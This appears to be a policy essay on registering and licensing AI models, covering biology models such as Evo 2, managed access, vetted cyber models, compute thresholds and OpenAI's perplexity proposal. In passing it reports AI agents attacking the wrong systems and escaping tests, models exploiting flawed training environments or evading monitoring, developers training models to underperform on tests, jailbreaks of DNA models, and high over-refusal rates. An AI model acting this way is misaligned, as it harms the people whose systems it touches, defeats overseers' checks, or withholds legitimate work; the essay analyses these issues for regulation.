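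Supporters can answer that the government already has much of this power, as the shutdown of Fable showed, and that a statute would at least impose rules on it. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs presents SAFE AI as combining strong oversight with due process. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, and written reasons would give a court something to review. In their letter, ARI and its allies also ask for transparent and independent evaluations, which would make it harder to invent a safety problem.

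The answer is reasonable, but the history of drug licensing suggests that legal protections can work slowly. In 2011 the Health Secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA, which wanted to let girls of all ages buy a morning-after pill without a prescription. In 2013, 12 years after campaigners first petitioned the agency, a federal judge found that her decision had been politically motivated and lacked scientific support, and ordered the FDA to lift the restriction. An AI company's model would be obsolete after a delay that long, so a licensing law would need short deadlines for the courts as well as for the regulator.

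## Specialised models for biology and cybersecurity

The bills in Congress mostly concern large general-purpose models, but a model built for one field could be dangerous at a much smaller size. A register could include such models if developers had to register them based on their training data. Registering specialised models would achieve less if general-purpose models acquired the same skills, which has already happened in cybersecurity and has started in biology.

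### What models trained on DNA and proteins do

A genomic language model is similar to the model behind a chatbot, but is trained on DNA. It learns to predict how a sequence continues and so picks up statistical patterns in genes and whole genomes, as *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) explains. Biologists can use it to write new sequences or to estimate whether a mutation is likely to damage a gene. Other models work with proteins. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts their shapes, and the University of Washington's RFdiffusion designs new ones.

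One of the best-known genomic models is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a Californian research nonprofit, released in February 2025 for anyone to download. Later that year, researchers at Arc and Stanford University reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't.

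The same kind of ability could do harm. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of a tool that helps vaccine developers by predicting how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads, but that someone could also use to design a more dangerous variant.

A generated sequence is still far from a weapon, because someone would have to make the organism, grow it and find a way to spread it. The models also seem to be weak at generating most viral sequences. In *ViroBench* (2026), which compares DNA models on viral genomes, the largest Evo 2 model scored a match of about 27% with the real sequences when generating short viral genes, while random guessing among four letters would give about 25%. This is only mildly reassuring, because a gene can differ from the natural version and still work.

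### Evo 2 and the threshold of 2023

The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, and Arc trained it on about 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives its training compute:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Companies training models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found, but they didn't need permission to release anything. Evo 2 was trained with about 22 times the biological threshold, but President Trump repealed the order a month before Arc released the model. Even if the order had still been in force, Arc might have argued that a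 duty on "companies" did not apply to a nonprofit.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, large version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Evo 2, small version | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| A hypothetical virus model | 1 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The small version is so close to the threshold that it could fall on either side depending on rounding. Yet its match score on short viral genes in *ViroBench* was only 0.4 percentage points below that of the large version, which used 22 times as much compute.

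The hypothetical virus model is a bigger problem for this kind of rule, because it uses less than a hundredth of the compute threshold. If a laboratory trained it on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked its predictions against new experiments, Carter and Butchello would put it in the highest of their four risk levels. They put a model trained on sequences from many kinds of life, but not yet tested in the laboratory, in the second lowest. A compute threshold could therefore cover the lower-risk model but not the higher-risk one. The EU's rules would probably cover neither, since they apply only to general-purpose models.

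A better test would be whether the developer trained the model on certain kinds of pathogen data, regardless of the model's size. Developers know what data they used, but many academic groups lack the expertise to measure what a model can do. The test would also exempt most biologists, because few of their models are trained on such data.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

As a precaution, Arc trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants. Unlike a filter on a website, this kind of safeguard stays with the model when someone downloads it.

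*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well leaving data out of Evo 2's training works as a precaution. The researchers trained the small version of the model further on the kind of data Arc had left out, then measured how well it modelled viral sequences, predicted the effects of mutations and predicted virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes). The further training restored some of the missing ability, and the original model had already learned some relevant patterns from the data Arc kept. Leaving data out therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* mentions GeneBreaker, a project that tests whether jailbreaks can steer DNA models towards pathogen-related sequences.

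Retraining would also limit what a register could achieve. Arc could truthfully register Evo 2 as a model that was not trained on these viruses, but the entry would not describe a copy that someone else had retrained. The law could require that person to register the new version. Most academic groups would probably comply, but someone planning an attack would not, and the regulator would have no easy way to find the copy.

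Evo 2 also has defensive uses. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) used it to look for possible threats in metagenomic data, which is DNA from mixed samples such as soil or sewage. The researchers kept their code and data private because of the risk of misuse, but offered to share them with suitable people after reviewing each request. Individual research teams often make such decisions without common rules.

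### Managed access to tools and data

Carter and Butchello propose common rules in a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation. Their voluntary framework sets different conditions for downloading a model and for using it through an API, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for suspicious use and keep safeguards in place.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through an API |
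|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Trained on sequences from many kinds of life, not tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
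| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and tested with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

If access requires only that a user be legitimate, an institutional email address might be enough. If users also need a reason for access, they might have to show identification or scientific publications, and if they need a specific project, they might have to send grant documents. Even the strictest of these checks are lighter than the ones companies that sell made-to-order DNA carry out when a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen's. Carter and Butchello think this is appropriate because a model supplies only information, whereas the company ships physical DNA.

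The framework is hard to apply to a model that has already been released, such as Evo 2, whose weights Arc has let everyone download. Evo 2 resembles the example at level 2, so only identifiable users should be able to download it, and the successful bacteriophage designs might justify a higher level.

Some of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about fairness, because checks on legitimacy tend to favour researchers at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, especially in the Global South. An API can partly make up for this, since its users don't need expensive computers or much technical skill. But vetting users year after year is difficult for a small laboratory whose staff keep changing, so the framework recommends shared platforms that would vet users for many developers. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans to use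 managed access for its AI platform, along with an autonomous agent that would flag possible risks.

Another option is to control the training data. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that an international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter limits on training AI with the most sensitive biological data. One proposal sorts pathogen data into five levels, with stricter technical limits at each higher level. Data controls would affect general-purpose models as well as specialised ones, and would work before a dangerous model existed. They can't do much about the many genomes that are already public, so they would be most useful for new experimental results.

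Data controls would also have to cover models trained on the data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* describes 304 runs on Evo 2 that tested whether a user who sees only the model's output can make it reproduce sequences from its training data. If this works on a model trained on restricted data, offering that model through an open API could leak the data.

### The Select Agent Program

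The United States already has a register for dangerous pathogens and toxins, though it does not cover AI models. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories that possess, use or transfer listed agents, such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus, must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or with APHIS, the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service. Each laboratory names an official responsible for compliance, writes safety and security plans, keeps records and accepts inspections.

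This registration works as a licence because regulators can refuse or withdraw it, and it covers only particular agents, activities and places. Possessing a listed agent without registration can lead to up to five years in prison. Civil penalties for breaking the programme's rules are up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation.

Anyone who handles the agents also needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks fingerprints and records for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction. For 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program reported 8,902 active assessments, 18 people denied access and 196 inspections. The small number of refusals could mean that the checks achieve little or that people who expect to fail don't apply.

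A background check cannot reliably predict what an approved person will do later. The FBI concluded that a scientist who worked legitimately with anthrax at a US Army laboratory mailed the anthrax that killed five people in 2001. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

The programme has also had administrative problems. In the programme's early years, APHIS tracked registered laboratories with paper records and spreadsheets, and gave some of them provisional registrations without checking that their security plans were adequate. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review from 2015, found that the available penalties were hard to match to the seriousness of a violation. It also recommended finding out why some inspection reports took more than 30 days.

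*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after Congress tightened the rules, to measure the burden on research. More researchers published more papers, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But each paper took roughly two to five times as much research funding. The rules may not explain all of this, because the government greatly increased biodefence spending after the 2001 attacks, and new laboratories take years to produce results.

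A similar programme for AI could register the institutions that hold the most dangerous biological models and check the people who use them. Inspectors could find out who has copies of the weights, whether former staff still have access and how well the institution protects its computers. The programme's costs are a reason to limit this to models at Carter and Butchello's highest level.

Regulating dangerous models differs from regulating pathogens in two ways. The government can publish a list of pathogens that changes slowly, while a list of dangerous models would soon be out of date. A model is also far easier to copy than a pathogen is to grow, and it can be sent to another country electronically. Bacteria multiply too, so inspectors have never been able to rely on counting vials, but a culture has to be physically transported.

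### Models for vetted users

Some AI companies already run their own version of such a programme. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in April 2026. Its first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reported that only vetted businesses in the United States could apply. In May, OpenAI extended access to biodefence developers and US government partners. By September, eligible organisations anywhere in the world could apply, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), and in October the company offered sponsored access to academic laboratories.

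OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains how the June version differs from the company's public models. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. To prevent misuse, the company relies mainly on choosing its customers carefully, and it doesn't use automatic monitors to block answers as the model produces them.

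OpenAI requires applicants to show that they do legitimate research, have a credible use for the model and can control who uses it. It also verifies that private applicants are real businesses. Customers decide which of their staff need the model, and must remove those who no longer do. OpenAI monitors for misuse and can restrict or revoke access. Under the Select Agent Program, by contrast, the FBI checks every person.

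In cybersecurity, companies created similar programmes partly because ordinary models refused legitimate work. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI responded with two levels of access under a programme called Daybreak. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, Fortune, 2026) reported that Google also had an offer in November. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had followed the same approach since April.

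| Offer | What vetted users get | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | General-purpose models with fewer cyber restrictions | Reviewing code, analysing malware, investigating incidents |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Models trained for advanced security research, including GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers | Simulating attacks and building tools for authorised tests |
| Google's Fairwind | Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber safeguards | Defensive security |

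Daybreak has two levels because OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, even without its outer filters, refused some requests that could serve either attackers or defenders, such as testing the security of a system that customers were using. The company trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to accept more of this work. Users must verify their identity, secure their accounts and accept monitoring, according to SecurityBrief UK. They may test only systems that they own, operate or have permission to test, and OpenAI bans them from building Daybreak into products for their own customers. Without this ban, a vetted company could pass the model's abilities on to people nobody had checked.

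The results so far come mostly from OpenAI. Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. The Linux attacks could give someone with an ordinary account full control of a machine. These results are a good reason to let defenders use the model, but they give equal reason to worry that an attacker could use it through a stolen login.

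OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that a researcher sets for authorised work, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Vetting users would not by itself prevent a model from attacking the wrong system, as several AI agents did in 2026.

These companies all choose their own customers and write their own rules. If OpenAI bans someone for misuse, it doesn't have to warn Google, so the person could apply there next. A public register could fix this by recording who runs each programme and how they check users, and by letting companies share serious bans. People would need a way to appeal, because a mistaken entry could end a security researcher's career.

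### Dividing skills between general and specialised models

A law could turn these programmes into a general system. Models open to everyone would lack the most dangerous skills, or at least refuse to use them, while registered models would keep those skills and be available only to vetted people. Most people would hardly notice, because work such as accounting doesn't require a model that can attack Linux. Security researchers would get a model that did the job without constant refusals, and the regulator would have a short list of models to watch.

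In cybersecurity, general-purpose models already have advanced hacking skills. OpenAI classes its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework. Before OpenAI added its usual safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cyber tasks, but a register that listed only GPT-6 Cyber would omit another model that is very capable at hacking. Removing this ability from Astra would be difficult, because a model that is good enough at coding to fix software can usually also find ways to break it.

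Biology looked more promising, since some of the dangerous skill depends on specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models did as well as others on unrelated tasks. They were also much more resistant to later attempts to teach them the missing material than models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool.

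Filtering worked better in *Deep Ignorance* than it did for Evo 2, perhaps because viruses share many patterns with the genomes that Arc kept in Evo 2's training data. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* were small by current standards, and filtering may not work as well for a frontier model that can infer some of the missing knowledge.

Training a model to refuse questions leaves more of the knowledge in place. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, published the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In another evaluation, it found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests. On the questions they answered, both did better than the newer model that SecureBio was evaluating.

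A regulator can't assume that a restricted life sciences model is more dangerous than a general-purpose one. On some of OpenAI's tests related to biological threats, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer. This is not surprising, because OpenAI had not specifically trained Rosalind on virology or on creating biological threats.

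General models can also do some of the work of specialised ones. In 2025 OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, a model it had trained specially to work with proteins. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the laboratory results:

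- GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets. Of 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) showed binding, with at least one success for each target.
- In a separate experiment, the researchers tested 182 redesigned sequences for six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Of these, 128 (70%) showed binding.
- Of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) could still bind to their targets.

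The original RFdiffusion paper reported a success rate of 19%, well above 10.9%, though the two figures come from different experiments. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models in the first experiment to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which designs to test. On MotifBench, a computer-based test of protein design, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. But a newer, unreleased OpenAI model produced acceptable designs 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

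Designing a protein that binds to a target is a normal part of drug research and much easier than designing a dangerous virus, so these results do not show that GPT-6 could design such a virus. But they make it risky to base a law on the assumption that general models will stay behind specialised ones. A general model can also operate specialised software for its user. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, could run protein-design workflows and reproduce published biological AI tools. Even if a general model could not do a design task itself, it could help an inexperienced user do it with a tool that anyone can download.

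The division would work best where a specialised model depends on data nobody else has, such as results from new experiments on dangerous pathogens. A general model could reproduce the software but not the data. A register of such models could be short, with checks on users similar to those of the Select Agent Program. In cybersecurity, it would make more sense to register the general model and its less restricted versions together, and to record each version's safeguards and who can use it without them.

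## Which models each regime would cover

The regimes use such different tests that one model can face strict rules in one place and none in another. Five invented models make the differences easier to see:

- a frontier model, which a very large firm trained for general use with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP;
- a mid-sized firm's general-purpose model, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP;
- a biology model, which a biotechnology company trained only on DNA with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as Evo 2;
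- a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, which a small company trained partly on the frontier model's answers;
- a cyber model, made by a start-up that downloaded an open-weight general model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, spent another 10²³ FLOP fine-tuning it to attack software, and posted the new weights online.

The table shows which models each regime would cover in early December 2026, assuming that the frontier model, the mid-sized firm's model and the distilled model all power public chatbots in the United States, the EU and mainland China.

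| Regime | Frontier model | Mid-sized firm's model | Biology model | Distilled model | Cyber model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice and safety duties | Notice and safety duties | Probably nothing | Basic duties, usually no notice | Nothing for the start-up |
| China's filing rules | Full filing | Full filing | Probably nothing | Full filing | Nothing for weights alone |
| New York's RAISE (register from 2027) and California's SB 53 | Covered | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
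| FRONTIER Act, July text (a bill) | Register, audit, licensed verifier | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Review if it is good enough at hacking | Same test, less likely to meet it | Probably nothing | Same test, less likely to meet it | Nothing, because it is open |
| US export controls | Licence if officials name it | Licence if officials name it | Licence if officials name it | Licence if officials name it | Little practical effect |
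| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI draft (proposals) | Almost certainly covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2023 US executive order (repealed) | Report to government | Nothing | Report to government | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the frontier model is easy to classify. Export controls could cover almost any model, because they have no threshold and the Commerce Department names the models they apply to.

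### The surprising results

The mid-sized firm's model falls between the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the American threshold of 10²⁶. In Europe, the firm has the same safety duties as the very large firm, whose model used 15 times as much compute. The mid-sized firm could reasonably argue in 2026 that its model is no longer among the most advanced, since the largest training run Epoch AI knows of used 25 times as much compute as its model did.

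China's rules are stricter for the distilled chatbot than for the biology model because they concern what the public reads, and the DNA sequences the biology model produces are unlikely to influence public opinion.

The biology model's compute is one-fiftieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but the Act would probably not cover the model even if it used more compute. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives requires a frontier model to be a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model that reads and writes only DNA seems to fail that test. A government lawyer could reply that genomes from every kind of life are broad data and that biologists use such models for many tasks, but it would be harder to show that the model is designed for general output.

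This gap is odd because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons. The bill's emergency orders would not apply to the biology model either, since they cover only frontier models. The 2023 executive order avoided this problem. As LawAI explains, the order's general definition also required broad data, but its reporting rule had a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, whether or not they were general. Congress could copy that rule, but the Under Secretary who would run the federal register could not, because the bill lets that official raise the thresholds but not rewrite the definition.

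For the distilled model, the result under EU law depends on how the company made it. Suppose the frontier model has 500 billion parameters and writes 2 trillion tokens of text for the small model to learn from. Writing each token takes about two operations per parameter:

2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training the small model on 10 trillion tokens, including those 2 trillion, takes another 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is about 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter of the EU threshold. But the European Commission also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data that a developer discards. If the company generated ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, its total would be about 2 × 10²⁵, and it would have to notify the Commission.

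If the company instead started from a cut-down copy of the frontier model's weights, the total would apparently include all of the original training compute, because the Commission counts the compute behind any weights a developer reuses. Three small models of similar ability could therefore have totals that differ by a factor of more than 100. A company that bought the answers through an API might not know how large the frontier model was, so it could not calculate the total.

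The FRONTIER Act's definitions do not mention distillation. The bill requires a safety framework only for "each frontier model", so a very large firm that distilled its own frontier model would not have to cover the small version in its framework. However, an emergency order against a model would normally extend to later models that the same developer trained largely on that model's outputs.

The framework under Executive Order 14409 began with a hacking test, but it excludes the cyber model, the only one of the five built for hacking, because that model is open. In the EU, the start-up would normally become a provider if its fine-tuning used one-third of the original compute, but it used only 0.2%. The original developer keeps its duties but has no control over the start-up's copy.

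The FRONTIER Act might treat the start-up differently if it had begun with an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill's total includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so a hobbyist who briefly fine-tuned such a model might count as a frontier developer. But the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained the model "using" the required computing power, which suggests that the entity must have used that much itself. A court would probably prefer this reading, since the other would impose reporting duties on many people. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, was clearer. According to LawAI, its final version covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

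### Four ways to draw the line

Most of these results follow from the kind of test each regime uses.

| Test | When a developer knows the result | How it could avoid the rule | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from its plans | Distil a larger model, or leave work out of the total | Reasoning at run time, efficient training, small specialised models |
| Tested capability | During or after training | Test badly, or train the model to do badly | Abilities nobody tested, tools added later |
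| Developer's size or spending | Before training, from its accounts | Split the company or move spending to a partner | Small developers with dangerous models |
| Intended use | When it plans or markets a product | Describe the product differently | Misuse and unplanned abilities |

### Why compute is a weakening measure

Training compute is known in advance and is easy to measure and check. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable test at present, partly because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. LawAI objects that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. A rule based on two approximations can easily stop serving its purpose.

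It drifts partly because models can now gain ability while they run. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers. One with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, and 1,000 times as much to work through a million. None of that counts toward its training compute. Caputo (2025) warned early on, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that lawmakers were assuming progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs (the first and usually longest stage of training), just as companies were turning to reasoning.

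The timing of recent progress supports Caputo's concern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general index of ability began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning were starting to spread quickly, though this doesn't prove that they caused the acceleration. The legal compute totals would still reflect part of any gain from these methods, because both the FRONTIER Act and the Commission count reinforcement learning. The totals exclude the compute a customer uses on a hard question after release.

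Training also becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. A model with the same dangerous ability would then fall below the American threshold within a year and the European one within three.

California's legislators tried to deal with two such changes in different versions of SB 1047. The May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, so it would have kept up with more efficient training. After objections that the bill would hold back innovation, the final version dropped this clause and required a training cost above $100 million. LawAI points out that this requirement narrowed the definition, whereas the dropped clause had widened it. As the price of compute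 fell, the requirement would have kept models that cost less to train from coming under the law.

The FRONTIER Act follows the final version of SB 1047 in this respect. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds every two years, taking better algorithms into account, but could only raise the thresholds.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating developers, largely because of these problems. A company's annual spending doesn't depend on whether its newest model gained its skills from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a larger model's answers.

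The 2026 incidents strengthen the argument. When an AI agent escapes from a test, the cause may be how the company set up the test, secured its computers or monitored the agent. A rule about the company's practices can address all of these, even for models it never releases.

The FRONTIER Act is only partly developer-based. A company becomes a frontier developer only by training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could spend $10 billion on a series of models trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and remain outside the law. Many of a covered company's duties also apply only to its frontier models. A more consistent developer-based law would cover companies based on their spending and require them to assess any of their models that might be dangerous, including small ones.

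Companies can also game financial tests. The FRONTIER Act counts the combined revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, so that a company can't avoid the test by splitting into smaller ones. But it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or that another controls, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent company owns directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might well correct it, but Congress could fix it by adding one word.

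The more serious weakness is that a high spending threshold would miss the companies behind the biology, distilled and cyber models, and perhaps the mid-sized firm too. Lowering the threshold enough to include a start-up would also cover thousands of harmless businesses. Developer-based rules therefore suit the risks of running a very large AI company, such as theft of its models and accidents during testing, but do little about dangerous models from small developers.

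### Testing capability and asking about use

A capability test comes closest to measuring the danger itself. It could pick out the distilled model from thousands of harmless models of the same size. Officials could test the cyber model without anyone's permission because they can download it. To test a model that a company uses only internally, they would need the company's help, and the result would come too late to require better security during training.

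A law can define a high-risk capability by a particular test and passing score, or it can describe the capability in general terms. The 2023 executive order's broad definition was general and covered models that someone could "easily" modify to make them dangerous, even if they came with safeguards. Covering easily modified models suits open-weight releases, because officials could act on the original model before anyone fine-tuned it. But developers and officials could argue at length about what counts as easy, which is why the order's reporting rule relied on compute.

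Rules based on intended use work best for products with a single purpose. They would fit the biology and cyber models, but not a frontier model that may be better at hacking than the cyber model even though nobody designed it for that. The start-up could also describe its model as a tool for defenders, and this might be true, because security teams use many of the same techniques as attackers.

Training data is harder to redescribe than a product's purpose, but companies could still game a rule based on it. If a law covered models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, a company could add ordinary text until the sequences made up less than half of the data.

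Since the tests fail in different cases, a law could use them for different decisions. A developer's size could determine which developers must keep the regulator informed, and capability tests could determine which models need extra rules. Specialised biology models could fall under the rules if they use sensitive pathogen data, regardless of the developer's size. This would be more complicated than a single threshold, but it would match the known risks much better.

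### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. If a model always gives the right token a probability of 50%, its loss is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower loss or perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

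Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea eight days later, calling for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards before each increase.

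OpenAI also published its models' losses on a fixed sample of its own code. Stanciuc reports that GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and that the company's latest models have losses below 0.8. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave to the right token rose from about 37% to 45%. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

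The main attraction of perplexity for a regulator is that it reflects training efficiency. If a company trains a better model with the same compute, a compute threshold won't reflect the improvement, but the loss usually will. A company can also forecast the loss fairly well before a training run is finished, so perplexity keeps some of compute's advantage of being known early.

Comparing models from different companies would be difficult because the models divide text into tokens differently, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose one model splits a document into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 800 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 800 and predict the document equally well, but the first appears better. A regulator could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number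 of characters. It would also need a common test text that no company had trained on.

### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

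His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, not what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures he used, which come from Anthropic's internal score for general ability.

| OpenAI models compared | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly the same | 127 for GPT-4o, 142.5 for o1 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 for GPT-4.5, 149 for o3 |

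A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. OpenAI's own data supports the objection. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so nearly all of the progress between them must have come from later training and reasoning.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. This is probably the biggest problem with using loss as a legal threshold. To cheat on a compute threshold, a company has to hide a huge amount of computation on expensive machines, which leaves bills and records.

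A limit that applied only to pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning riskier than pretraining because a model may learn to exploit flaws in its tasks instead of doing what people want. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and he reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Perplexity would not settle the harder cases among the five models either. The biology model's loss on DNA can't be compared with a chatbot's loss on text, and the start-up's brief fine-tuning would leave the cyber model's original pretraining score unchanged. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what a regulator needs to know, but nobody can measure them fully until the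 model exists.

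## Registration compared with broad limits on access

Registration leaves nearly everyone free to use a model, including the few people who will misuse it, whereas a broad limit on access stops those few only by stopping most other people too.

### What a register can and cannot do

Registration takes developers little work because they already have most of the information, such as who owns the company, how much compute they used for training, and the results of their own tests. Customers barely notice the register. Registering a harmless model wastes some paperwork, but if officials take that model off the market for a month, its developer may never get the customers back.

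A register also gives lawmakers facts they need to write later rules. Before Congress sets a limit on models' hacking ability, for example, it would help to know roughly how many models the limit would cover and who makes them. China can at least count its public AI services. Officials also need to know whom to call in an emergency.

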